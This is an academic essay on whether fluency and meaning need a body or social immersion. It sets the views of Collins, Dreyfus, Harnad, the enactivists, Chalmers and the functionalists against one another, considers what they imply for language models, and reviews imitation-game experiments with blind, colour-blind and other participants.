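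To refute the hypothesis, you would need someone who had the ability and every opportunity to learn the talk but still gave themselves away. Support for it would have to come from someone who passed after learning from talk alone. Collins and Evans admit that both conditions are rare and "very easy to forget".

The hypothesis is hard to test because a defender can explain away any failure by saying that the person hadn't spent long enough among the practitioners. To make it testable, you have to say beforehand how much immersion is enough. Collins and Evans partly do this by ranking cases by amount of immersion. Blind people, who have heard sighted people talk all their lives, come first, followed by Collins's ten years with the physicists and then the year or two of an ordinary fieldworker. If even a lifetime isn't enough, the hypothesis is doubtful. Collins and Evans did not really believe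 it when they began testing blind people in 2007, and were surprised not to find the point at which it failed. They have since said that it needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

Other sociologists have objected that being near the practice matters. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people who are more immersed in the practical side of a trade understand it better. Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the talk, so the finding doesn't separate the effect of being near the practice from the effect of hearing more talk. When Ribeiro and Lima pressed the point, Collins (2016) answered that the idea of physical closeness was ambiguous and that research on it would not bear on interactional expertise. But such research could bear on it. If two groups had talked with surgeons equally and at length, and only the group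 that had also stood in the operating theatre could pass as surgeons, the strong hypothesis would be false.

People who learn a practice through conversation can also learn only what its practitioners talk about. Collins gives the example of war, where soldiers are often unwilling to describe the front line to people who weren't there, and much of what the young hear instead is jingoism. However well young people listen, they may have no way of learning what the soldiers know.

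### Why the machines of the time would fail

Collins thought talk could teach a great deal, and a computer doesn't need a human body to process words. But he wasn't hopeful about computers, because he thought nobody knew how to get a machine into the conversation.

In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins starts from Dreyfus's point that a program needs further rules to determine when its rules apply. One such rule is that you bring a bottle of wine to a dinner party but buy one at a restaurant. People can tell which of the two they are at, and they know when to ignore the rule, such as when the host has just given up drinking. According to Collins, they know this because they have lived in a society where people give dinner parties.

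Collins gives the example of a sentence he typed: "My spell-checker will correct weerd processor but won't correct world processor." His spell-checker underlined "weerd", as its rules required. A human editor would leave both mistakes alone, because the sentence is about them. He proposed using passages like this as a short and very hard Turing Test. The judge would give the same passages to a person and a machine and compare their corrections, with no need for a conversation.

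In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch (1999) give a more general account of what such machines lacked, based on a distinction between two kinds of action. A mimeomorphic action is one that people are content to do in the same way each time, such as swinging a golf club or dialling a number. A machine can mimic it by reproducing the movements. A polimorphic action is one that has to vary with the social setting, such as writing a love letter or greeting somebody. If you greet a colleague in exactly the same words and tone every morning, it will soon come across as a joke or an insult. The same movement can also amount to different actions. You might sign your name to pay a bill, finish a love letter or surrender your country. You can't learn polimorphic actions by copying movements, because you have to understand the setting to know which movement it calls for.

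Collins uses this distinction against Dreyfus's emphasis on bodily skill. Dreyfus had pointed out that cyclists may fall off if they start attending to how they balance. Collins agrees, but thinks this only shows that human brains are slow. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would topple slowly enough for the rider to keep it up by following written instructions. Balancing is mimeomorphic, and engineers have built machines that do it with gyroscopes and feedback. Riding in traffic is polimorphic, because the conventions differ between China and America and a cyclist has to pick them up by living there. Both skills feel equally automatic to the rider, so we can't tell from the rider's experience which of them a machine can have.

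This is a good argument about bicycles, but Collins put the limit for machines in the wrong place. *Ways of going on*, a 1997 paper that applies the distinction to medicine, states that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions. By 2008 Collins was more careful. He said that there might or might not be a reason in principle why a machine could not ride in traffic, but that no foreseeable machine could. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through traffic in several American and Chinese cities without having been socialised in either country, and language models can recognise that the misspelling "weerd" is deliberate. Collins could reply that these machines learned from enormous records of what socialised people do and write. If so, a machine can get from records at least some of what he thought it could get only by living in a society.

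He meant much more than exposure to examples. Like Dreyfus, he scorned the robot Cog, but his complaint was that its builders hadn't begun to think about how to socialise it. He argued that rewards and punishments would not be enough, because even a baby, with a perfectly good human brain and body, would not grow into a social adult if raised on those alone.

He also thought that members of a society help to change its language. Anyone can try out a new word, but the group decides whether it catches on. A properly embedded machine would have to suggest new words, judge whether they would catch on, and accept it when they didn't. This is more than the Turing Test requires, since a person who never coins a phrase can still hold a good conversation.

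### What happens when contact stops

The language of a practice keeps changing as the practice does, so Collins and Evans describe interactional expertise without practice as parasitic. They expect that if the people who only talk about the work were cut off from the people who do it, their language would wither or become distorted. Collins adds in *Interactional Imogen* that people who only talk could never have created the language.

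Collins's own understanding of the physics got worse after the mid-2000s, when he started going to fewer meetings. In 2015 he and several physicists answered a set of technical questions, including why a future detector should be underground. Collins wrote that the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, for which a shallow tunnel would be enough. When he later marked everyone's answers without knowing whose they were, he thought the physicists had got this one wrong. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier. Physicists had since decided that the air had little effect and that the serious problem came from tiny ripples in the ground, which would require a much deeper tunnel.

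Collins could repair a mistake like that with a short conversation, but he was more troubled by no longer knowing whom to believe. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost all credibility, published a paper that looked respectable. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. The physicists had decided to ignore it because of who wrote it, and no outsider could have learned that from the paper. In September 2015, when LIGO detected its first gravitational wave, Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he roughly knew only 20. He reckons he would have known around 40 of them a few years earlier. Without knowing the senders, he couldn't tell how seriously to take what they wrote.

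These stories are good evidence that fluency needs regular contact with the people who use the language. But they are about one man losing touch with a community, and a physicist who retired to the country would presumably go out of date too, so they don't show that fluency fades faster in someone who never did the practice. They also don't show what would happen to a whole community of talkers without contact with practitioners. Collins and Evans say that the parasitism claim still needs testing.

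### The objections of Selinger and Mix

In their reply to Collins's 2004 paper, Selinger and Mix objected that he had applied the concept of interactional expertise too broadly. He used it for activists, journalists, critics, sociologists and science administrators as if they all had the same kind of knowledge, and Selinger and Mix thought a stricter concept would be more useful. They also thought he had neglected the special skills that some of these people have, such as explaining one group's expertise to another.

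Collins and Evans call the study of those special skills "entirely reasonable", but separate it from the basic idea that people can learn to understand a practice from talk. They also came to want a stricter concept, and warned against "interactional expertise lite". By that standard, having interactional expertise in a science requires knowing which published papers the specialists take seriously, as the physicists did with Weber's. Parents who campaigned against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine did not have it, however much they had read or cared.

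In the same paper, however, Collins and Evans extend the concept to how men and women understand each other's lives, and admit that it might end up covering all of language. Selinger and Mix therefore had a point, because the wide version may well be true but is no longer limited to anything as demanding as the argument with Barish.

Their other objection was that Collins treats the body as no more than the sum of its parts. Some people become fluent without sight, others without hearing or without much use of their limbs, and he infers that language needs hardly any body at all. But people who can learn a language without one of these abilities might not be able to learn it without all of them. The parts that a disabled person has may work together to give that person a sense of front and back, of moving and of being in a place, and learning a first language may depend on that.

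In the exchange published as *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Collins accepted that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he said that the body Selinger's argument required was still a "vestigial thing", far from the skilled body of a surgeon or a tennis player. He thought it would be more useful to find out whether and how the ability to become socialised declines as the body becomes more minimal.

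By 2020 Collins was calling this vestigial body the "generalised body", meaning one with the usual senses, a front and a back, and a feeling for gravity and movement. He argues that it can't explain why cats don't talk, or why a coach would need to have played the sport, since people who have never played have generalised bodies too. He says it bears only on whether a computer without robotic parts could be intelligent.

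Dreyfus asked that question in 1967, and Collins no longer disagrees with him outright on it. He accepts that computers may need a generalised body, but he wants those who think so to prove it and to say how much of that body could be removed before language became impossible. His work with the physicists can't settle the matter, because he already spoke fluent English and had a working human body when he began it.

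## Views on which both are needed, or neither

Long before Collins asked for proof that a computer needs a body, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad offered an argument based on how words get their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of unfamiliar marks is defined only by more unfamiliar marks, so the reader goes from one definition to another forever.

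Learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary is very difficult if you already speak another language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it, because they have a first language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible if Chinese is to be your first language. A rule-based AI program is like a learner with no first language, because it handles symbols by their shape alone. The symbols have meaning only for the program's users, just as the meaning of a book is in its readers' heads. Grounding, the connection between words and what they are about, therefore has to come from something other than more words.

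Supporters of rule-based AI replied that you only have to connect the program to the world "in the right way", for example by plugging in a camera. Harnad thought this left out the hard part, which is picking out the things a word refers to. He proposed that a system learns through its senses which features distinguish horses from donkeys, and the word "horse" then names something it can recognise. Once it can also recognise stripes, you can teach it "zebra" by telling it that a zebra is a striped horse.

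Harnad's speaker therefore needs senses for some words and other people for the rest. His later example is a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. Alone, she must learn by trial and error which are safe. Someone who already knows can tell her, provided she understands the words for the features that distinguish the safe ones.

*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) describes an attempt to count how many words need grounding in this way. Harnad and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. They then looked for the smallest set of words that would let you learn all the others from definitions alone, which is the smallest set whose removal leaves no circular chains of definition. It has only about 1,000 words. A dictionary has many such sets, all within a core of about a tenth of its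 words. Harnad warns that lexicographers write for adults, and that children surely learn far more than 1,000 words directly.

On this account, Harnad has little reason to disagree with Collins about the physicists. Collins already had his basic vocabulary when he met them, so they could teach him the rest by talking. The two would disagree about a machine that starts with no grounded words.

### The Total Turing Test

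Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, proposed a harder version of Turing's test because people can do much more than type. In the Total Turing Test, a robot must do everything people can do "in the real world of objects and people", so well that nobody can tell the difference. The robot doesn't have to look human.

Harnad supports the robot version with an argument about the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined that a computer had passed the Turing Test in Chinese and that he then carried out its program by hand. He would produce the same answers without understanding any Chinese, so he concluded that the computer didn't understand Chinese either. Harnad accepts this, but points out that the argument fails for a machine that sees. If Searle receives only the signals from the machine's light sensors, he isn't doing everything the machine does. If he does the sensors'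 job himself by looking at the objects, he sees them.

Searle's argument doesn't work against robots, but a robot might fail to understand for some other reason. Harnad admits that no test can prove that anything has a mind. He says the Total Turing Test is only a stricter version of the way we judge each other. But we also credit pen pals with minds, and he concedes that a text-only test might be enough to convince us.

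His case for the robot therefore depends heavily on his forecast that a machine without a robot's abilities would be unlikely to pass even the text test. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" when it knew them only from "hearsay". He repeated the forecast in *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008). Robert French, who thinks a machine can't pass without humanlike experience, argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that it would also need "a body essentially identical to a human body". If so, adding a robot to the test would be pointless, because passing the text test would already require such a body.

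The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar prediction in 2020. In their story, an octopus taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to predict their messages. When one of them asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to. Language models now give sensible answers to such questions. They have read far more than two people's messages, but Bender and Koller thought that no amount of text alone would be enough.

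Harnad admits that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, surprised him. In his 2024 paper, which he wrote as a conversation with the model, he says that nobody really understands how it does so well. But he hasn't changed his mind about meaning, and he compares the model to a dictionary, whose words are "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote it. You can learn what a zebra is from GPT-4 because you already know about horses and stripes, but in his view GPT-4 can't learn it that way because none of its words are grounded to begin with.

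Harnad's 1990 argument may not apply to language models, since he said in it that neural networks are not symbol systems. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) replies that a similar problem arises for any model trained only on text, whatever happens inside it. That seems right, because the words such a model receives are no more connected to things than the marks in the Chinese dictionary.

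A better reply to Harnad is that a huge amount of text is very different from a dictionary. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large bodies of text "somehow mirror the world", and that language models therefore have an elementary kind of grounding. Harnad suspects that language at this scale takes on something of the shape of what it describes, but he doesn't call that grounding. Someone who has never been to sea can draw a good chart of a coast by comparing hundreds of other charts, and the result is still a chart of the coast, which favours the reply. Harnad could answer that this person at least knows what a coast is.

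### Speaking as something living bodies do

A robot could pass Harnad's test and still have nothing at stake, which enactivists would consider a serious defect. Enactivism is the view that mind arises in the activity by which a living body keeps itself alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which matters to it because it would die without food, whereas nothing matters to a thermostat in that way.

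In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher extend this view to language. They build on "participatory sense-making", which takes at least two agents who each have their own needs and standards. When such agents interact, the exchange can take a course that none of them chose. An argument can make you lose your temper, for example, and a lively class can arrive at an idea that no one person in it had.

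People also become who they are by adopting each other's ways of talking. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, give the example of a phrase that a colleague always uses to end meetings. When you first borrow it, you feel that you are imitating her, but after a while it is how you talk. On this view, you can't separate the body's contribution to language from society's, because speaking is something that vulnerable bodies do together. Dreyfus's account of the skilled individual omits other people, and Collins's account of the fluent talker doesn't cover what people have at stake when they speak.

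Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reject the assumptions that a language is a complete thing that can be modelled and that data could capture all of it. They argue that speaking is embodied, participatory and precarious, and that language models have none of these features. Their examples include "algospeak", the coded vocabulary people use to get past online moderation software, such as "unalive" for "kill". People who coin these words risk losing their audience or their account, and have to invent new words when the software starts to detect the old ones. A language model can learn what "unalive" means, but it doesn't face these risks.

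Cuffari and colleagues also deny that language models are agents in the required sense, because an agent has to maintain itself, have standards of its own and regulate its own dealings with its surroundings. Language models depend on people to keep them running, and the measure of error used in training comes from outside them. Cuffari and colleagues compare using a language model to talking with a library, where the human does all the sense-making.

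This is a claim about meaning and what it takes to be a speaker. It doesn't imply that a machine will fail the Turing Test, and Cuffari and colleagues accept that on the surface its conversation can be indistinguishable from a person's. They cite one telling difference, from a study of early ChatGPT users by Rasenberg and colleagues. A user might write that files were about to follow, and ChatGPT would start a long answer without waiting for them. But this is weak evidence about bodies, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be an eager assistant, and a developer could presumably train a model to wait.

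Books are also a problem for this view. Cuffari has argued that reading a novel can be participatory sense-making, because readers feel the author guiding them even when the author is far away or dead. So the other party need not be present as a living body. She and her colleagues reply that a novel has a particular person behind it, whereas a language model recombines the words of many people. But they grant that some very old texts also combine many people's work, and they wonder whether readers need only imagine an author, which a chatbot's users can also do.

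Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, offers what I take to be the best general reply.

 

He distinguishes the conditions that enable human thinking from the limits on any possible thinking. People locate a noise with a shortcut that suits the distance between their ears, but it doesn't follow that all thinking consists of such shortcuts. Similarly, human beings may learn to speak only because they are vulnerable and need each other, but a machine might learn in another way.

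### What people share with animals

The philosopher Walter Gulick, whose position is close to Collins's, has objected to one part of it. Collins thinks that animals, which have no language, can perform only mimeomorphic actions, and he calls this sharp division between people and animals "Social Cartesianism". Gulick answers that research on animal intelligence contradicts it. A dog that begs from the children but not from their father seems to be adjusting its behaviour to the people around it. Gulick argues that human language depends on the embodied intelligence we share with animals, and that Collins underrates this intelligence.

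Collins and Gulick also differ over what people everywhere can recognise. Collins allows, with qualifications, that simple shapes such as circles and cones might be common to all cultures. Gulick thinks water, stones and other people, which every human body has to deal with, are much better candidates.

Gulick's objection is about intelligence more than conversation. He accepts that since the arrival of deep learning, we should judge machines by whether they achieve the same goals as people, not by whether they follow explicit instructions. He thinks machines still can't bring together all the needs and goals of a human life, or cope when some of those needs and goals fail.

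Gulick is probably right about animals, but Collins could give up his view of them without much damage to his main claim, which is about what an individual can learn from talk. Collins already accepts that the human brain evolved along with the human body. To refute his main claim, Gulick would have to show that each speaker needs to have used these animal skills. Language models are fluent without ever having used them, which makes this hard to show for fluency, though not for intelligence in Gulick's wider sense.

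### Thinkers without senses

Harnad and the enactivists agree that language needs some bodily contact with the world. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a being could think without ever having been able to sense anything. He calls such a being a "pure thinker". It has no sight, touch, feeling of its own body or mental images.

The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to this, a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Avicenna thought the man would still be certain that he existed. But the floating man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers turns to an imaginary AI system that thinks only about arithmetic. It might judge that one plus one is two and then prove that there are infinitely many primes.

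Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason it is not. He considers the likely reasons and finds no good argument that all thoughts depend on the senses, the body, action or the environment, though some clearly do. Arithmetic, for example, may require mental action, but it is hard to see why it would require bodily action.

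A pure thinker could also think about itself, about causes and about possible laws of nature, but it would have only a partial grasp of "red", "loud" or "dancing". Chalmers compares it to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. A pure thinker also couldn't think about Barack Obama in the ordinary way, because nothing would connect it to him.

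Chalmers then supposes that the pure thinker can send and receive text. Now it can think about Obama, because the people who use his name are connected to him through a chain of other speakers. Most of us are connected to Avicenna in this way. So a community of speakers can provide the link to the world that Harnad wanted from the senses. Society therefore has a part in Chalmers's account, though receiving messages is much less than the immersion Collins had in mind.

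Chalmers is writing about thought and meaning, and he concludes only that a lack of senses is no reason to deny that language models think. He doesn't claim that they do. He also predicts that if a text contains the same information as a set of pictures, a powerful enough model should answer written questions equally well from either. He notes that GPT-4 scored about the same on many standardised exams with and without the ability to process images.

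Harnad could object that Chalmers just gives his thinker the concept of two. A pocket calculator can also add one and one, and we don't suppose it is thinking about numbers. Chalmers would say that the part a concept plays in a system's reasoning is what matters, but anyone persuaded by the Chinese dictionary argument will doubt that this is enough. Chalmers also explains little about how a pure thinker could come to exist. He thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think, so he leaves open how much of a body a human learner needs.

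### The right organisation, however acquired

Functionalists hold that a state is a thought because of its role in a system, meaning what causes it and what it leads to. On this view, it doesn't matter what the system is built from or, in the simplest version, how it came to be organised that way.

Chalmers mentions a case, in the style of the philosopher Peter Unger, in which a being comes into existence exactly like a person who once had senses and has lost them. The being has never sensed anything or lived among people. If it can think, as a functionalist of this kind would say, then neither a bodily nor a social past is strictly necessary for thinking.

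Wolfendale gives a real example of different minds thinking about the same thing. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved that you can turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, provided the surface can pass through itself. Nobody could picture how at the time, but several mathematicians eventually worked out a way, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. Wolfendale sees no reason why aliens or AI systems with very different bodies couldn't join in such work. But Morin still had hands and a sense of space, so his case shows only that mathematicians can do without sight.

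Searle's supporters argue that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. Harnad points out that a simulated aeroplane can't fly and a simulated furnace can't heat a room. But a simulated calculation is a calculation, and functionalists think understanding is more like calculating than flying. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues on these grounds that language models duplicate understanding and don't just simulate it.

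Collins can accept the functionalist claim that a machine with the right organisation would be fluent wherever that organisation came from. His complaint was the more practical one that nobody knew how to produce it without social life. Functionalism doesn't settle whether training on text produces that organisation, so we have to find out by examining the models and what they can do.

The positions lead to different expectations of a machine trained only on text:

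| Position | Mainly about | What it requires | Prediction for a text-only machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, on the broad reading | Intelligence | A body and needs much like ours | It will not be intelligent |
| Collins | Test performance | Social embedding, perhaps with a minimal body | It will fail a well-designed test, unless its training counts as embedding |
| Harnad | Meaning | Senses and action for basic words, other people for the rest | Its words will mean nothing to it; he also expected it to fail the test |
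| Enactivists, such as Birhane and McGann | Meaning and agency | Living bodies that speak together and have something at stake | It may talk like a person but will not be a speaker |
| Gulick | Intelligence | Embodied animal intelligence as well as language | It may achieve particular goals but not manage a whole human life |
| Chalmers | Thought and meaning | No senses beyond text input | It could think, with a partial grasp of words like "red" |
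| Functionalists | Thought and meaning | The right internal organisation | It depends on what the training produces |

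## What people can say about experiences they have never had

Part of the dispute between Dreyfus and Collins is about people, and researchers have tested that part. The strong interactional hypothesis holds that talk alone can make someone as fluent as a practitioner. A fair test of it requires people who have heard a great deal about an experience they have never had, and a judge who has had it.

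### The game as a method

Collins and Evans's imitation game has three players, who sit apart and exchange typed messages. The judge belongs to some group, such as people who are blind. The non-pretender also belongs to the group and answers naturally. The pretender does not belong to it but tries to answer like someone who does. Judges make up their own questions. They typically ask six to eight before deciding who is who, according to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021).

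Researchers run the game in both directions because they learn more from comparing the two results than from either one alone. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about red and green since infancy. If hearing this talk is enough to learn to speak as colour-sighted people do, they should pass as colour-sighted, and the judges should do no better than chance. Most colour-sighted people have spent little time listening to colour-blind people talk about their lives, so the judges should easily catch them when they pretend to be colour-blind.

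Collins and Evans's measure of how well the judges do is the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong + undecided)

The ratio is 0 if the judges do no better than chance and 1 if they are always right. It is negative if they are wrong more often than right.

Suppose 20 nurses each try to spot a hospital manager posing as a nurse, and 12 are right, 4 are wrong and 4 can't decide. The ratio is (12 − 4) / 20, or 0.4. If the undecided nurses had tossed coins instead, two would probably have been right and two wrong, and the ratio would still be 0.4. Now suppose 20 managers each try to spot a nurse posing as a manager, and 7 are right, 6 are wrong and 7 can't decide. That ratio is only 0.05. Collins and Evans would conclude that the nurses know more about the managers' world than the managers know about theirs.

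The ratio can vary a lot between small samples. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), a page about the research project, mentions plans for many extra rounds in Cardiff to find out how large a sample had to be before the ratio stopped changing much from one round to the next. Collins had already had trouble with noisy results in the late 1980s, when he tried and failed to show that women were better than men at detecting men who pretended to be women. Collins and Evans now blame this partly on an inefficient design, and say that with a better version both men and women can spot the pretender more often than chance would explain. So if judges in a small game fail to spot a pretender, the game may have been too crude.

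### Colour and pitch

Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and a colleague ran their first games with interactional expertise in mind from 2004 and published them in 2006. The games were small trials meant to show that the method worked. Colour-blind people posed as colour-sighted to colour-sighted judges, and in the control games colour-sighted people posed as colour-blind to colour-blind judges. In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, Collins said that the colour-blind players were "indistinguishable from color perceivers". The colour-sighted players were much less convincing as colour-blind people.

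In the games about pitch, the people who lacked the ability belonged to the majority rather than the minority. Someone with perfect pitch can name a note on hearing it, without another note to compare it with. Few people can do this, so those who can grow up surrounded by people who can't. The researchers therefore expected people without perfect pitch to fail when they pretended to have it, and they did. People with perfect pitch were better at pretending to lack it.

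The pitch result supports Collins because it separates the effect of lacking an ability from the effect of not hearing people talk about it. Colour-blind people and people without perfect pitch both lack a form of perception, but only the colour-blind have spent their lives listening to people who have it. If lacking the experience gave pretenders away, both groups should have failed.

But the colour games are a weaker test than they sound, because most colour-blind people can see colours. The common forms of colour blindness make it hard to tell red from green, but not blue from yellow. A player with one of these forms knows from experience what differences in colour look like, and has to learn about only some of them from talk.

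Ribeiro and his colleague Francisco Lima later argued that the games measure the judges' skill more than the pretenders'. Colour-sighted people tend to believe that colour-blind people read traffic lights only by the position of the lamp. Colour-blind people know about this mistaken belief, so a colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and catch anyone who gives the stock answer. A colour-sighted judge has seldom had to think about what is distinctive about seeing in colour, and may not think of such a good question. If so, colour-blind pretenders may pass partly because their judges are less skilled.

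Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, agree that all three players affect the result, but point out that the pretender still has to give plausible answers. They also note that a colour-blind judge who knows what colour-sighted people believe must have learned it by talking to them, and that this knowledge is itself interactional expertise. Both points are fair, but if the judge asks easy questions, plausible answers show only that the pretender knows the easy parts of the subject.

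### A sociologist among physicists

Collins took a similar test himself. A gravitational wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven said they couldn't tell which set was his, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. That gives an identification ratio of (0 − 2) / 9, or about −0.22.

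The rules made this easier for Collins. Collins and Evans report that they banned mathematical and algebraic questions, and that nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. They edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance. All nine judges read the same two sets of answers, so the result depends heavily on how Collins and one physicist happened to answer seven questions.

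The ban on mathematics is the most serious of these restrictions. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, objects that a single mathematical problem would have exposed him. According to the review, Collins and Evans reply that physicists don't do mathematics in meetings or when they judge papers and grant proposals, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

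The ban on mathematical questions is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether Collins could follow the physicists' conversation. But the strong hypothesis covers any test that uses language alone, and equations can be typed in a message. The Turing Test also allows mathematical questions, and one of Turing's own sample questions asked for the sum of two numbers. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that someone can learn through conversation to discuss physics in words as physicists do.

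The same reviewer argued that a physicist from another field would be a better referee for a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass this test. The 2015 test in which Collins gave an outdated answer about underground detectors provides some evidence on this. A physicist at Cardiff set eight questions for it. One asked which kinds of telescope astronomers should use to follow up a detection a day later, and another asked how a laser ten times as powerful would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work.

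Several groups then marked all 72 answers, in random order and without names, on a scale from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"). The highest possible total for eight answers was 32 and the lowest was 8. Collins gives these average totals:

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew his work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
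|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers, one of whom had learned about the subject from seminars and papers he read for review committees. This counts against the reviewer's view, at least for questions that need no calculation. It doesn't show that Collins would be better at finding an error in a paper, which may well require the mathematics he lacks. When he marked his own answers four months later, he marked them generously, though he recognised only two of them.

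The other social scientists gave every group between 17 and 20 points. If they had been the judges in the first test, almost anyone could have passed it. A pass is meaningful only if the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, which is easy to check by having the same judge mark answers from people who don't know the subject. Collins ran this check in 2015 but not in the test that made him well known.

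Collins later asked two physicists from another university, neither of whom worked on gravitational waves, to mark the answers. One gave scores that don't fit the other results, with 25 points for the specialists and 19 for Collins, about what the astronomers and social scientists got. Collins found this puzzling and wondered whether the marker had noticed something about his style. This is only one marker, but it would be worth knowing what an outsider saw that four specialists missed or ignored.

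### Blind players and a tennis ball

The games with blind people come closer to testing what people can learn from talk alone, because a blind person can't learn about sight by standing near people who are using it. Collins and Evans recruited players who had lost their sight in the first years of life. They told the judges this and instructed them to ask only about adult life, so that the players couldn't rely on early memories.

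One sighted judge asked how accurately a person can see where a tennis ball lands, and whether anyone could tell a ball that touched the line from one that missed it by a millimetre or a centimetre. A blind player pretending to be sighted gave a good answer, better than many sighted people would have given. The player said that tennis players are often badly placed to judge because they are not usually parallel with the line, and that even a line judge couldn't detect a gap of one millimetre, "if you think how small 1 mm is".

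Overall, blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Collins and Evans concede that the experiment is imperfect but say it "gets close". They argue that one blind player would not have come across tennis, or even millimetres, before losing their sight.

But the player could have learned about millimetres by touch. The dots in a Braille letter are about two and a half millimetres apart, and Braille readers distinguish them with their fingertips. Someone who has handled small objects and heard that sighted people have to be in line with an edge to judge it could work out the rest. The answer shows that a person can talk well about seeing without being able to see, but the player may have drawn on experience of touch and space as well as on talk. This makes it hard to rule out Selinger's objection that people extrapolate from the body they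 have.

A blind player's success also doesn't show that talk can supply the experience of seeing. In *Blind mans bluff and the Turing test*, Clifton (2004) argues that people blind from birth could plausibly pass as sighted if they prepared well enough. He calls this a "lying game", because the player repeats sighted people's reports of experiences the player has never had. Clifton concludes that a computer could pass the Turing Test without being conscious. Collins can agree with all of this, because his hypothesis is about how people talk and judge, not what it feels like to see.

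### Crossing the street

The street-crossing experiment by Arsal and colleagues gave a less favourable result for Collins. They asked eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and describe what they would notice and decide. Everyone did this twice, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group.

Blind speakers answering as themselves described listening to the flow of traffic, finding the button, and using the direction of the cars or the line of the kerb to walk straight across the road. Sighted people pretending to be blind also mentioned traffic noise and beeping signals, but their descriptions were much shorter, averaging 184 words compared with 338 for the blind speakers. One blind speaker, pretending to be sighted, described watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver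 who was about to turn right.

New participants then read the descriptions one at a time and judged whether each was genuine, without being able to ask questions. The researchers scored them with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell two things apart, separately from any general tendency to say yes. A d′ of 0 means performance at chance. A judge with no such tendency would be right about 63 percent of the time at a d′ of 0.67 and about 68 percent at 0.94.

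| Judges | Telling blind speakers from sighted pretenders (d′) | Telling sighted speakers from blind pretenders (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 (not clearly above chance) |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges could spot sighted people who were pretending to be blind, as Collins would expect. But sighted judges could also spot blind people who were pretending to be sighted. The strong hypothesis implies that the sighted judges should have failed, because blind people have heard sighted people talk all their lives.

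Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus's view may explain this. A sighted person can get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes, whereas a person blind from birth cannot try out sight. Collins and Evans could appeal to the exception they now make for some conditions present from birth, but that would make the hypothesis much less bold.

A better defence is that sighted people hardly ever discuss how they cross the road, so a blind person may spend a lifetime among them and hear very little about glancing at a traffic light. Tennis players and commentators, however, often argue about line calls. If this defence is right, blind pretenders should do better on visual topics that sighted people talk about a lot. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

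Another possible explanation is that some judges recognised the way other students talk. Seven of the eight sighted speakers were undergraduates, and the ordinary sighted judges were mostly students too, with an average age of 21. The blind speakers were 47 on average. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the mobility specialists, whose average age was 45, also did better than chance.

A small game could easily miss an effect of this size. If judges are right 63 percent of the time, a game with twenty judges will produce about 13 right answers, but judges who were only guessing would do at least that well about 13 percent of the time. When Collins says that colour-blind players were "indistinguishable", the safe reading is that any difference was too small for the earlier games to detect.

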